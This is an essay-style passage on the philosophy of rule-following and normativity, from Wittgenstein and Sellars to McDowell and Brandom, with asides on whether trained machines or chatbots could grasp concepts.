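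Frost's theory sets a more demanding test. The same parameters produce a model's true and false sentences, so both come from a single source. But that source would also have to be directed at knowledge, so that a false answer is a failure of the capacity that produced it. Next-word prediction gives little reason to think the source is directed at knowledge. Preference training gives a better reason, but Frost would probably not accept it as sufficient. An appeal to training describes the capacity in terms of causes and selection, and he denies that such descriptions can capture what a fallible capacity is.

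For Searle, none of these differences between models matters. A modern chatbot's billions of parameters came from training rather than a written rule book, but a computer still runs the trained model by doing arithmetic that a man in a room could do with a pencil, given enough time. Adding a camera or training the model further does not change that. On Searle's view, the chatbot has no thoughts that could be mistaken, and it would need something besides its program to have any.

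## The view that norms are learned by being trained into a practice

Searle assumes that the man in his room can follow the rules in the rule book. The Austrian-British philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) thought that this ability needed an explanation and that another rule couldn't provide it. He thought people can follow rules because others have trained them, by showing them how, correcting them and getting them to carry on in the same way. Sellars turned this idea into a detailed account of how a child who merely responds to red things becomes someone who can think that a thing is red.

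### Rules for reading rules

Suppose the rule book contains a table, like one in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), with incoming characters on the left and replies on the right. The man reads straight across, but someone else could read diagonally, pairing each character with the reply one row down. The publisher could print arrows at the top to show how to read the table, but a reader might follow an arrow from its head to its tail. A note on how to read the arrows would also need interpreting, so if following a rule always required an interpretation, nobody could ever begin.

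Putting the rule in the mind doesn't settle how to apply it, as Simpson explains in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting* (2013). Someone who hears the word "cube" may picture a cube. If she calls a triangular prism a cube, she seems to have gone against her picture, but the prism fits it under some method of projection. She could also picture the right method of projection, but that picture too could be applied in more than one way.

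Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. The man in the room reads straight across because he learned to read tables as a boy, and the diagonal reading never occurs to him. Training can stop the regress because it changes what he does, whereas an instruction only gives him something else to interpret.

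Simpson thinks Kripke was therefore wrong to find a sceptical argument here. Kripke's sceptic assumes that the woman who answers 125 has interpreted "plus" in one of many possible ways, and asks what fact makes that interpretation hers. On Simpson's reading, she hasn't interpreted it at all. That fairly describes how people do sums, but it also describes the forgetful clerks, who write 115 without hesitation. Training may explain why people stop interpreting, but something must still make their answers right or wrong.

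Part of Wittgenstein's answer is that people have to agree a good deal before they can be right or wrong about anything. He compared this with measuring. If people got a different length every time they measured the same table, they wouldn't be measuring. But getting the same result each time doesn't make the table a metre long. In the same way, "red" would have no use if people hardly ever agreed about what is red, but their agreement doesn't make a white card red.

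This leaves much unexplained about how a standard comes to apply to a particular learner. Luntley, in *Training, Training, Training*, observes that Wittgenstein's appeal to practice can seem meant to end philosophical work. Sellars said more about how the training is supposed to succeed.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

In a 1954 essay on language games, Sellars found a similar regress in the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A child can't obey a rule unless she understands it. But a rule such as "Call red things 'red'" is itself a sentence, so she would need a language before she could learn her first one. If she instead only comes to behave in ways that happen to fit the rule, there is no regress, but the rule has nothing to do with why she says "red".

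Sellars proposed *pattern-governed behaviour* as a way between these two options. *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) describes this as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendencies that fit the pattern and weakened those that don't. The creature doesn't have to intend the pattern. Sellars compares this to the so-called language of bees, whose patterns come from natural selection, though parents can shape a child's behaviour deliberately.

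Sellars distinguished two kinds of rules. Some concern how things ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, and people ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved. Nobody can obey these rules like instructions, since clocks don't act and people can't feel sorrow simply by deciding to. Others concern what someone ought to do, such as wind the clock. The two kinds are connected, because if a clock ought to strike on the hour, its owner ought to do whatever makes that likely.

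In Sellars's view, a spontaneous "This is red" is a response like sorrow, not a deliberate action like winding a clock. A person can decide to look in the next room, but she can't decide to take it that there is a burglar in it. Likewise, a child doesn't decide that a tomato looks red to her. The rule that covers her response is therefore about how things ought to be, namely that children ought to respond to red things with "red". Her parents accept this rule and conclude that they ought to repeat the word, smile when she gets it right and correct her when she doesn't. Because they follow a rule about what to do, the child comes to conform to the rule about how things ought to be before she can understand it.

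The rule helps to explain why the child says "red", because her parents had it in mind when they trained her, whereas no one had the laws of astronomy in mind when the planets settled into their orbits. But the parrot's owner also had a rule in mind when he handed over the nuts. If a trainer with a rule were enough, the parrot would be describing the tomato as much as the child is. Sellars therefore also distinguishes the child from the parrot by how the word "red" is connected with other words and with action.

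### From echoing "red" to rejecting "red and green all over"

Sellars held that any language needs three types of pattern-governed behaviour:

- **Language entry:** the speaker responds to things she perceives, and to some of her own states, with suitable words.
- **Moves within language:** the speaker goes from some words to others in patterns of valid inference, and avoids combinations that break the rules of logic.
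- **Language departure:** the speaker follows words such as "I will now raise my hand" by raising her hand.

Suppose a father holds up a tomato and says "red", and his daughter Nell repeats it. At this stage she is only copying him, and would have repeated "blue" just as readily. After some weeks of smiles and corrections, she says "red" without a prompt when she sees tomatoes and fire engines. This trained response to what she sees is called a language entry, and a parrot can learn it too.

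Nell then learns "green", and at first she calls the same ball red one minute and green the next. Her father says, "It's red, so it isn't green." When the ball is striped, he points to a stripe of each colour. Gradually, calling a patch one colour comes to stop her from calling it the other. Sellars thought that avoiding such combinations was by far the more important part of using words meaningfully. He gave the example of someone who utters "It is not raining" but is also disposed to utter "It is raining and it is not raining", even when the weather matters a great deal. It would be absurd to report that this person had said that it is not raining.

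Nell can say both "red" and "green", and she has learned not to call something green all over when she calls it red all over. A parrot that knows only one word also never says "red and green all over", but that is because it lacks the words, not because it has learned that one rules out the other. Nell also learns to go from "red" to "coloured", and to take the red one after saying "I'll have the red one".

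One day Nell's little brother says that his ball is red and green all over, and she tells him that it can't be. Until now she has only avoided combining the two words herself. When she rejects the combination in someone else's speech, she is responding to words as well as to balls, and she is doing some of the training that her father did. When she stops halfway through a sentence and corrects herself, she is training herself too. In time she may even propose new standards for using words, which her parents did not teach her to do.

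Sellars thought that a child gropes towards all of these achievements at once. He warned against imagining them as the layers of a cake, with words for things at the bottom and words about words on top. This matters because he held that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word, a principle Brandom takes as a slogan in *Articulating Reasons*. Nobody masters the use of "red" before mastering some related words.

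Sellars called his model of thinking "Verbal Behaviorism" and admitted that it was radically oversimplified. In the model, to think that the ball is red is to say so aloud or to be about to say so. Silent thought begins when a child learns to keep her thoughts to herself.

Gauker (2025) makes a more damaging complaint, that Sellars doesn't clearly explain what the moves and transitions of a language are. Nell may go from "tomato" to "ketchup" as reliably as from "red" to "not green", and her parents may have encouraged both, so Sellars needs to explain why only the second helps give her words their meaning. He can't answer that only logical connections count, because he expects a child to learn to say "Lightning, so shortly thunder", and lightning without thunder is not a contradiction. Without a clear principle, it is also unclear how much of the network a learner needs before her noises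 become words.

### When the adults' courtesy ends

Adults talk with Nell while she is still learning to talk. When she reaches for a cup and says "red", her father answers, "You want the red one." Sellars remarked that a child's early noises are words only "by courtesy and anticipation". The philosopher Meredith Williams made a similar thought central to her reading of Wittgenstein. In *The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein’s Later Philosophy* (1994), she holds that a beginner's noises count as judgments or requests because people who have mastered the language take them that way. In a passage that Simpson quotes, she writes that the beginner speaks "only by virtue of a courtesy extended to the learner".

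The courtesy helps Nell learn which similarities matter. *Blind obedience* (2011), a review of a later book by Williams, credits her with finding in Wittgenstein a problem about "normative similarity", or what counts as the same again. A cherry resembles a tomato in colour and a green marble in size, and nothing forces Nell to go by colour. At first the adults supply the relevant similarity by accepting "red" for the cherry and refusing it for the marble. Eventually she finds the cherry and the tomato obviously alike in the way that matters for "red", and no longer needs the adults to tell her.

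But if this courtesy is what makes someone a speaker, it could never end. *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the ‘courtesy’ of elders* (2016), a set of lecture notes from the University of Warwick, illustrates this point with a palace. The notes argue that, on Williams's account, a person is in the palace if those already inside speak of her as being there. That is odd, because a child could then gain an ability simply because others said she had it.

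The objection goes further than the passage it attacks, which is about what a beginner's utterances count as, not what a competent speaker can do. A trainee pilot flies under her instructor's licence until she has her own, but that licence doesn't give her the ability to fly. The second half of Sellars's phrase also helps here. Parents who chat to a doll extend it the same courtesy they extend to Nell, but with Nell they are anticipating something that will really happen.

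So the courtesy ends when the learner can do for herself what the adults have been doing for her. Simpson says that a practitioner makes moves in a practice *as* moves in it, in the light of its norms. Someone who has learned to measure can take a measurement, defend it if challenged, and question other people's. He adds that there is no sharp line between novice and practitioner, and that where people draw it depends on the subject and the purpose. For example, Nell may be a full speaker about the colour of balls and still a novice about money.

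### McDowell on upbringing

A community that trains people in norms may create those norms or only teach people to recognise them. The South African philosopher John McDowell defends the second view in *Mind and World* (1994). He begins with Aristotle's account of character, in which a well-brought-up child first acquires good habits and later comes to see for herself why some things are worth doing. McDowell calls the resulting habits of thought and action *second nature* and uses the German word *Bildung* for the upbringing that produces them.

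McDowell extends this account from ethics to reasons of every kind. Nell's upbringing teaches her to recognise that a ball's being red all over is a reason to deny that it is green. It was a reason before she could recognise it, and it would still have been one if her parents had overlooked it. McDowell can therefore easily explain what would be wrong if a whole town added like the forgetful clerks, because the townspeople would have missed reasons that were there to be recognised. Anyone who thinks that the community creates the norms has to explain what the townspeople would have missed.

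McDowell also rejects the idea that reasons exist in a realm of their own, unconnected to human life, because it would then be a mystery how an animal could come to detect them. He sees no mystery in people growing up, learning a language and becoming responsive to reasons. His account is persuasive about how people come to recognise reasons, but it explains very little about what makes something a reason. McDowell doesn't think this needs further explanation, though readers who want to know where norms come from may feel that he has changed the subject.

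*Unbounded Naturalism* raises another worry, that *Bildung* trains people in whatever concepts their community happens to have and leaves them little room to criticise those concepts. McDowell replies that people can criticise any of their concepts, but only while relying on others. He borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank only while standing on others.

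Simpson's example of the word "acid" shows how a discovery can become a definition and later stop being one. People presumably first discovered that acids turn litmus paper red. Chemists later used this as a definition, and later still they replaced it with another, on which an acid is a proton donor. They stopped using the old definition without having found it false. A person needs some training before she can take part in changes like these. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who keeps interrupting his teacher to doubt whether things exist or whether words have meanings. He compared this pupil to someone who opens a drawer, finds that what he wants isn't there, and then keeps closing and opening it to check again, because neither has yet learned how to look for something.

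### Must a learner already know right from wrong?

The main objection to this approach starts from one of Wittgenstein's own arguments. A father points at a cat and says "cat". His daughter could take him to be naming the animal, its colour or the number one. The Warwick notes give a similar example with a person's name. Someone who thinks the name refers to the person's shirt will expect to hear where it was made, and will be puzzled to hear that it is taller than Sally. So pointing can define a word only for a learner who already knows what kind of thing the speaker is naming, as someone learning a second language does.

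Wittgenstein concluded that a first language has to begin with training instead of definitions. But training seems to have the same problem. When Nell's father frowns at "green", she could think he is cross about her loud voice. To learn from the frown, she apparently has to understand that he is correcting her word, so she must already know that words can be right or wrong.

Fodor argued for an even stronger conclusion, that training can give Nell a name for a concept but not the concept itself. If learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis, then Nell learns "red" by testing the hypothesis that the word applies to red things. She can't form that hypothesis unless she can already think of things as red.

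Sellars can deny that Nell starts with hypotheses. A frown can make her less likely to say "green" whether or not she understands why her father is frowning, just as nuts changed what the parrot did. This answers Fodor's argument for her first steps, but it leads to what the Warwick notes call the bootstrapping problem, which is how any amount of this conditioning can give her a grasp of right and wrong.

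Sellars answers that children learn the words for criticism the same way they learn other words. Nell learns to say "No" and "That's wrong" in response to mistakes, as she learned to say "red" in response to tomatoes. These responses are patterns, but Sellars points out that adults' thinking consists of patterns too. Jones thinks, "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith reasons that he is entitled to the first claim, that anyone entitled to the first is entitled to the second, and that he may therefore state the second. Only Jones has inferred the second claim from the first, while Smith has reasoned about what he may say. But both men moved from premises to conclusion without stopping to consult a rule, so an opponent who denies that Nell is thinking because her steps are only trained patterns must deny that Jones and Smith are thinking too.

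This is a strong reply to anyone who says that thinking always means obeying a rule one has in mind. It is weaker against those who ask why training works on Nell but not on the family parrot, which the family also talks to but which never learns to defend what it says. The British philosopher Michael Luntley argues that a pupil must bring some reasoning capacities of her own, though not the full innate language of thought that Fodor believed in. Simpson answers that Luntley's position is hand-waving once he gives up that innate language, and that a child's natural reactions, in the right social setting, are enough. But the child brings those reactions with her too.

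Luntley is therefore right that the learner's own make-up matters, but it doesn't follow that she must begin with a grasp of correctness. People can learn chess without already knowing its rules, though they need a good memory. Experiments are needed to find out whether infants begin with a sense of right and wrong uses of words, or only with simpler tendencies such as looking where an adult looks.

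This view has a second gap, which no fact about Nell can fill. Her parents could train her because they already understood the rules, which they had learned from their own parents, but somebody must have spoken first. Sellars can say that the earliest patterns of speech arose the way the bees' patterns did, and became rules when people began to correct one another. But then the first people to correct others had not been trained by anyone who understood the rules, and Millikan could say that biological functions had supplied a standard before any correcting began.

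### How far a machine could follow Nell

Sellars's definition of pattern-governed behaviour is not limited to living things. It requires the learner's tendencies to grow stronger when they fit a pattern and weaker when they don't, which can happen in a machine. It also requires trainers who adjust the machine because they think its responses ought to fit the pattern. It matters which pattern they have in mind. Trainers who reward a machine for calling red things "red" are applying the same rule as Nell's parents, but those who reward it for printing whatever word an author wrote next are applying a different one.

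A machine that handles only text can learn moves from words to words, and can learn to avoid "red and green all over". It can't learn to respond to red things because it can't detect them, and if it can't act, it does nothing further after printing "I'll have the red one". A camera and a mechanical arm would let it detect red things and act. Searle thought that a camera would make no difference, but Sellars held that words get their meaning partly from their connections with what a speaker perceives and does, and a text-only machine lacks these connections.

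The machine could also learn to classify sentences and print "That's wrong" after some of them, but becoming a trainer is harder. When Nell corrects her brother, she holds him to a standard that also governs her own speech, and she keeps doing so when no adult is there to approve. A machine would have to do the same before its users could stop showing it the courtesy that adults show a beginner. Sellars gives no reason to think this impossible.

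Wittgenstein's starting point may be more of an obstacle for machines. On Simpson's account, adults encourage and redirect a child's natural human reactions until the child finds natural what the adults find natural. A machine doesn't begin with those reactions. If they matter only because they help a child reach the right patterns, a machine could reach the same patterns by another route. This fits Sellars, who separates a word's function from the material that carries it. But Wittgenstein wrote that people agree in a "form of life", and if sharing human reactions is part of what gives "red" its meaning, a machine could learn every pattern without fully being a speaker.

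McDowell's account raises the same difficulty, because a second nature develops from an animal's first nature, and a machine has no first nature. But he also holds that reasons are there whether or not anyone has learned to recognise them, so something without a human upbringing might come to recognise them in another way.

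## Brandom on social norms and derivative intentionality

Sellars explained how adults bring a child under norms that they already follow. Brandom, his younger colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, asked what it is for a group to have such norms. He set out his version of the social-practice view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). If he is right, everyone's thoughts depend on other people to be about the world.

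Brandom is trying to explain *sapience*, not *sentience*, which a cat also has because it can feel pain and notice a mouse. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he said that language makes people sapient and not merely sentient. He credits the German philosopher Immanuel Kant with the idea that people differ from other animals in what they are responsible for, not in what they are made of. A person who judges that a tomato is red has to answer for that judgment, and others can ask for her reasons. So Brandom has to explain what makes someone responsible for a claim.

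### Porcupines and echidnas

In the first chapter of the book, Brandom rejects two accounts of norms. According to *regulism*, an action is correct if it follows a rule stated in words. This leads to a regress of rules for applying rules, as with Wittgenstein's table. Brandom infers that some norms must be *implicit in practice*, meaning that people can act correctly, and notice when others don't, without consulting any statement of the norm.

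*Regularism* avoids this regress by identifying norms with regularities in what people do. Suppose Ann says "porcupine" when she sees a porcupine, but also when she sees an echidna, an unrelated animal with similar spines. We want to say that she gets echidnas wrong, but as Brandom (2001) points out in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, we could equally say that she is correctly identifying porcupines-or-echidnas. He calls this *gerrymandering*, after the redrawing of electoral boundaries to get a desired result. If we are free to choose which regularity counts as the norm, we can always choose one that fits everything she does, just as Kripke's sceptic did with quus, and then nothing she does is a mistake.

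Brandom objects to the proposal that Ann's mistake is departing from what her community says, because the community's behaviour is as easy to gerrymander as hers. The proposal also makes it impossible for the whole community to be wrong. And communities don't literally say anything. Some members call the animal a porcupine and others don't, and anyone who counts the zoologist's answer but not the toddler's is relying on a norm again.

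### The hut and the leaf

Brandom next suggests that norms depend on how people assess one another. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree. The members don't need to have put this rule into words. They beat anyone who goes in without a leaf. Brandom calls the beating an *external* sanction, because we can describe it without mentioning any other norm.

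An action is incorrect if people would be right to punish it, whether or not they do. Someone who sneaks into the hut without the required leaf has done wrong even if nobody sees or beats her. If a short-sighted member beats someone who was holding a leaf, the beating is the mistake. But this explanation relies on another norm, the one that determines when punishment is right. Pain alone can't make an action incorrect. People burned by a hot stove soon learn to keep away, but they have only learned that touching it hurts.

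Suppose the members instead bar offenders from a festival. This sanction is *internal* because it changes what the offender is permitted to do. If she attends anyway, she breaks a second norm, and the sanction for that might be the loss of some other permission. Brandom thinks a community could have a whole network of norms enforced this way, without any beatings, so that there would be "norms all the way down" (quoted in Shapiro 2004, *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*).

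A stranger at the festival would see only people pushing someone away from a gate. To recognise this as exclusion, he would have to understand the rest of the network. So sanctions do not reduce norms to anything simpler. Brandom claims only that norms depend on people's practical attitudes towards one another. As Lauer (2009) explains in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, the account starts with two statuses, *commitment* and *entitlement*, which loosely resemble obligation and permission. People create these statuses by adopting two attitudes. They *attribute* a commitment to someone by treating her as having it, and they *undertake* one by licensing others to attribute it to them.

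### From chess computers to communities

Dennett, who devised the example of the drinks machine in Panama, also described the *intentional stance*. To take this stance towards something is to predict what it will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it will act sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess computer may think, "It wants to keep its queen and it has seen my bishop, so it will move the queen." Such predictions are often right, even if the player knows nothing about the program.

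Brandom gives this stance a normative reading. The player treats the computer as bound by the aims she attributes to it, so if it leaves the queen where it is, she says it has blundered. People do something similar with animals when they say a dog is barking up the wrong tree. Brandom counts both chess computers and animals as *simple* intentional systems. Their states are about things, and can go wrong, only because an interpreter takes them that way.

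The player herself can't be only a simple system of this kind, because she must already have thoughts about the computer to interpret it. If her thoughts depended in the same way on another interpreter, we would have to ask about that interpreter's thoughts, and so on without end. Searle would say that the player's brain gives her thoughts their content. Brandom thinks instead that the regress ends in a community whose members interpret one another, each treating the others as committed to various things. An anthropologist could describe this from outside, but the members would still be the ones giving one another's words their content.

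Brandom concludes that only communities, not individuals, can be interpreted as having original intentionality. He means that the practices of a community's members supply content without outside help, which no member could do alone. He isn't saying that a community has a mind of its own. Insofar as each person's intentionality is derivative, it derives from the other members of the community.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard noticed that "derives" has more than one sense here, and Shapiro takes up the point. The chess computer's intentionality derives from attitudes that an interpreter actually has, while a person's derives from norms about which attitudes people should have towards her. If Ann's neighbours all decided tomorrow to ignore everything she said, they would be treating her improperly, and she would still have beliefs. So a person's thoughts are not borrowed in the same way as the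 meaning of the lanterns in the Old North Church, and Brandom's conclusion is less startling than it first seems. But the conclusion also depends more heavily on the word "properly", which he still has to explain.

### Keeping score

Brandom's theory of meaning builds on these two statuses. In his view, the basic thing people do with language is make claims. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to it and takes on the responsibility of showing, if asked, that she is entitled to it. She also authorises others to repeat it on her word. In the interview with Marshall, Brandom says that the circumstances in which it is appropriate to make a claim and the consequences of making it determine which claim it is. Understanding a claim means being able to keep score, that is, to track how it changes what the speaker and the audience are committed and entitled to.

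Brandom gives the example of a person who claims that a coin is copper. Because copper melts at 1,085 °C, she has committed herself to the coin's melting at that temperature, in Brandom's words, "whether I know it or not". Suppose that Ann and Ben have an old coin and a small furnace, which Ben has set to 1,000 °C. Ben knows the melting point of copper, but Ann doesn't. The table shows the score as Ben keeps it.

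| Move | Ann's commitments | Ann's entitlements | Ben's commitments | Ben's entitlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann claims that the coin is copper | It is copper; it won't melt in the furnace | Both | None yet | Both claims, on Ann's word |
| Ben accepts this and concludes that the coin won't melt | No change | No change | It is copper; it won't melt | Both, on Ann's word |
| The coin melts, and Ben says that it can't be copper | No change | Neither, unless she can answer Ben | It melted; it isn't copper | Both, because he saw it melt |
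| Ann agrees and withdraws her claim | It melted; it isn't copper | Both | No change | No change |

The third move uses a relation Brandom calls *incompatibility*. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Ann can't be entitled to say that the coin is copper if she accepts that it melted at 1,000 °C. If she insisted on her claim without defending it, Ben would stop taking her word about coins, which is an internal sanction much like the ban from the festival.

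Brandom took the image of a score from the American philosopher David Lewis, who compared conversation with baseball. Baseball has an official score, but Ann and Ben each keep their own. After the first move, Ben counts Ann as committed to the claim that the coin won't melt. Ann's score doesn't include this commitment, because she doesn't know that it follows from what she said.

On Brandom's view, a parrot that squawks "copper" at coins has made no move in this game, because the noise commits it to nothing. Like Sellars, he therefore holds that nobody can have just one concept. He handles Gauker's worry about ketchup better than Sellars did, since he can say that the step from "tomato" to "ketchup" transfers no commitment. But he still has to explain which steps do transfer commitment, and he can't simply point to the ones that people encourage.

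### How everyone could be wrong

Lauer contrasts two kinds of norm that people create. If everyone in a village agrees on the proper way to greet a neighbour, that is the proper way. But they could all agree for centuries that a claim about the world was true and still be wrong. Any theory that traces the norms of thought to social practice has to explain why those norms aren't like the norms of greeting.

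Brandom's explanation begins with the difference between Ben's score and Ann's. Ben uses his own beliefs about copper to distinguish what Ann thinks she has committed herself to from what she really has. Ann does the same to him when she knows something he doesn't. Neither of them has final authority over what is correct, and a majority doesn't either. According to Brandom, objectivity consists in every scorekeeper distinguishing what is correct from what people take to be correct, including what the scorekeeper took to be correct yesterday.

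This explains how one person can see another's mistake, but not how everyone could be mistaken at once. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom compares two claims, that a swatch of cloth is red and that someone is entitled to say so. If no thinking creatures had ever evolved, the swatch could in principle still have been red, but nobody would have been entitled to say anything. The two claims are incompatible with different things, so on Brandom's account they have different contents. Anyone who understands both can therefore see that everyone could agree on the colour and still be wrong.

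A community can also discover such a mistake without help from outside. Brandom (2006), in *Intentionality as a Pragmatically Mediated Semantic Relation*, imagines a community that applies the word "acid\*" to any liquid that tastes sour and infers that the liquid will turn the chemical phenolphthalein blue. (Real phenolphthalein doesn't behave this way.) A member then finds a liquid that tastes sour but turns the chemical red. Her community's own rules commit her to saying both that the chemical will turn blue and that it has turned red. She must give something up, perhaps the rule that every sour liquid is an acid\*. Nobody had told her that the rule was bad, and until then everyone had accepted it.

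The same could happen to the clerks who all write 115 for 68 plus 57. If they put 68 coins and 57 coins in a box and count them, they will find 125. Their practice of counting then conflicts with their practice of adding, and they have a reason to change how they add.

It's harder to explain a mistake that would never come to light. Brandom can say that the clerks might be wrong even then, because "The answer is 115" and "We all accept 115" have different contents. But this assumes that their sentences already have contents that go beyond what the clerks accept, and the theory was supposed to explain how social practices give sentences such contents. In his reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom acknowledges that Habermas ended his summary of *Making It Explicit* by doubting whether its account of objectivity succeeds. The doubt seems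 reasonable, because Brandom shows that people who keep score in his way will treat the world, rather than agreement, as the standard for their words, but he is less convincing about what makes it the standard.

### Shapiro's objection

Shapiro thinks that Brandom's treatment of truth undermines his main reason for saying that meaning consists in norms. Brandom believes that a theory of meaning must let us derive how it is correct to use a sentence from the facts that, according to the theory, give the sentence its meaning. Facts about speakers' dispositions seem to fail this requirement, for the reason Kripke gave, so Brandom proposes that a sentence gets its meaning from facts that are already normative, namely norms about which inferences are correct.

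But Brandom doesn't apply this requirement to truth. He relies on the fact that "The coin is copper" says that the coin is copper, and so is true if the coin is copper, rather than deriving its truth conditions from norms of inference alone. On Shapiro's reading, this means Brandom never tries to answer Kripke's sceptic by deriving the right answers to sums from norms.

Shapiro argues that the same reply works for inference. Suppose one sentence says that the coin is copper and another says that it won't melt at 1,000 °C. The step from the first to the second is correct if copper coins don't melt at that temperature. We don't need to add that norms gave the two sentences their meanings. Someone who thinks that meaning consists in speakers' dispositions can say the same thing. So Brandom's requirement no longer gives us a reason to prefer his theory to a dispositional theory.

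Shapiro accepts another part of Brandom's view, about what people do when they say what someone means. If Ann learns that a French visitor means copper by "cuivre", she may repeat his claim about a coin in English and rely on his authority for it. Someone who tells her what he means is giving her permission to do this. Talk about meaning therefore has normative effects, but it doesn't follow that meaning itself is made of norms.

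The objection is strong against Brandom's argument for his theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false or undermine the account of scorekeeping as a description of conversation. It also doesn't give the defender of dispositions a way to deal with the porcupines-or-echidnas problem, since it presupposes that the sentences already mean one thing and not another.

### The first community

Critics have also complained that Brandom's account is circular. It explains what people are committed to by how others properly treat them, but treating someone properly is itself a matter of norms. Joseph Heath, in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, calls the first chapter of Brandom's book one of its most unsatisfactory sections. He takes Brandom to be using the social norm as a *primitive*, something the theory uses to explain other things but does not itself explain. This is acceptable in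 a theory of meaning, provided that norms are easier to understand than meanings, but it would disappoint readers hoping to learn how norms came to exist.

According to Lauer, part of the charge is a misunderstanding. Brandom's account would be circular if it explained having thoughts in terms of people who already had thoughts about one another. But when Brandom says that Ben takes Ann to be committed, he can point to what Ben does, such as relying on Ann's word or asking her for a reason, rather than to one of Ben's thoughts. Lauer compares this with tennis. A rule book can specify what counts as a serve, but specifying it isn't playing tennis. In the same way, Brandom wants to specify what people must do to count as saying something, without using words like "mean" and "believe". He calls this *expressive bootstrapping*. He doesn't have to show that words like "mean" translate into his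 vocabulary of commitments and entitlements.

This defence works for meaning but not for norms, because "commitment" and "entitlement" are already normative words. Lauer himself thinks Brandom fails to account for genuine norms where he claims to. On Lauer's reading, Brandom eventually dissolves the problem by recognising two standpoints that can't be reduced to each other. A participant holds people to norms, while an observer merely describes what they do. That is probably the best way to read Brandom, but it doesn't answer the observer's question about where norms come from.

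Suppose two early humans have never lived under any norm, and one shoves the other for taking his food. On Brandom's account, the shove is a rebuke only if the two already treat each other as bound by something, and neither can start this alone. Brandom could reply that they start together. But they have only habits and shoves to start with, and the first chapter argues that these fall short of norms.

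The change may have been gradual. French had a beginning even though it had no first speaker. But the parents of the earliest French speakers already had a language, while a gradual account of the first norms has to begin with creatures that had no norms, or at least none of the kind Brandom describes.

### Millikan's bacteria

Millikan can start her explanation much earlier, with bacteria. Some bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes and swim in the direction they point. Magnetic north is also downwards there, so the bacteria reach deeper water, which has less of the oxygen that is toxic to them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them the other way, into water that poisons them. For Millikan, the magnets' direction represents where the oxygen-poor water is, so the poisoned bacteria have gone wrong much as the frog does with the pellet, even though no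 community set the standard.

In *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, Brandom points out that many familiar norms can't explain how thoughts have content, because they depend on orders or intentions that already have content. A soldier ought to march northwest because his sergeant ordered him to, and a painting ought to hang a certain way up because the painter intended it. Biological functions don't have this problem, and Brandom grants that Millikan's account, which relies on them, has no hidden circularity. He calls it by far the most sophisticated project of its kind.

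Brandom's obvious response is that the bacterium isn't responsible for anything. It can't take back a claim or give a reason for one, and nothing it does rules out anything else it does in the way that calling a sample "copper" rules out saying it "melted at 1,000 °C". This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the bacterium is under no norm. Brandom should therefore claim only that society creates the norms of claiming and inferring. That narrower claim is easier to defend, and it allows the two early humans to begin with signals that already had a biological function. This makes the origin of norms less mysterious than if they began only with shoves.

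### A fox and a carpenter

In his 2006 lectures *Between Saying and Doing* (published in 2008), Brandom allows animals a kind of aboutness that comes before language, which he calls *practical intentionality*. He finds it in anything that acts, checks the result and adjusts what it does next. A fox does this when it changes direction because the rabbit it is stalking has moved, and a carpenter does it with every nail. Brandom calls such activities "thick" because nobody can say what hammering is without mentioning hammers and nails. He calls a written word "thin" because someone can describe the marks without saying what they refer to.

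*Discursive intentionality* develops out of this. A system has discursive intentionality if the only way to understand how it adjusts its behaviour is to attribute to it beliefs, preferences or intentions that we would express with whole sentences. Brandom also assumes that such a system must be sensitive to norms about what follows from what and what rules out what. Suppose the carpenter measures her last board and finds it too short for the door frame. She concludes that she doesn't have enough wood, gives up her plan to finish today and takes back what she told her customer. The fox changes course too, but it doesn't have to give up a claim because that claim is incompatible with another.

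In the lectures, Brandom grants animals more intentionality of their own than he did in *Making It Explicit*. There, a dog's intentionality depended on an interpreter, but a fox's pursuit seems to involve a particular rabbit whether or not anyone is watching. Brandom doesn't fully abandon his earlier view, since he still says that to describe a system in these terms is to treat it as directed at things. But if practical intentionality is the foundation of the discursive kind, it can't depend entirely on creatures that already have language. In that case, Brandom and Millikan are closer than their slogans suggest. Practical intentionality also requires little. A thermostat acts on a room and responds to the result, and a robot vacuum cleaner does something more like what the fox does.

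### Brandom on artificial intelligence

Brandom has no objection in principle to the idea that a machine could think. He told Marshall that AI researchers should use his ideas about inference and scorekeeping, and that one version of the computer game The Sims already used scorekeeping for its characters. But nobody thinks those characters are responsible for what they say, so a program can apparently store a list of commitments without having any.

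He distinguishes two ways of trying to build a thinking machine. In classical AI, which the American philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", researchers tried to turn everything people know how to do into explicit rules. Haugeland and his teacher Hubert Dreyfus objected that much of this knowledge is skill that nobody can fully write down, and Brandom's regress argument supports their objection.

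The other approach, which he calls *pragmatic elaboration*, is to try to build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities that don't involve talking. The model is long division. Someone who can multiply, subtract, and follow instructions such as "if the remainder is smaller than the divisor, go to the next digit" can do long division without any further ability. The question is whether some set of abilities that speechless systems have could be combined in the same way into the ability to talk.

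Brandom doubts it, and his main reason in *Between Saying and Doing* concerns how people update their beliefs. When Ann learns that a friend has moved house, she changes her belief about where to send a birthday card but not her belief about when copper melts. The move also changed endless facts about copper, such as how far every copper coin is from her friend's bed, but Ann ignores these without effort. Brandom argues that only a creature with language can pick out such complicated relations, so only such a creature has to ignore the right ones. If so, the ability to ignore the right ones can't be built from abilities that systems without language have.

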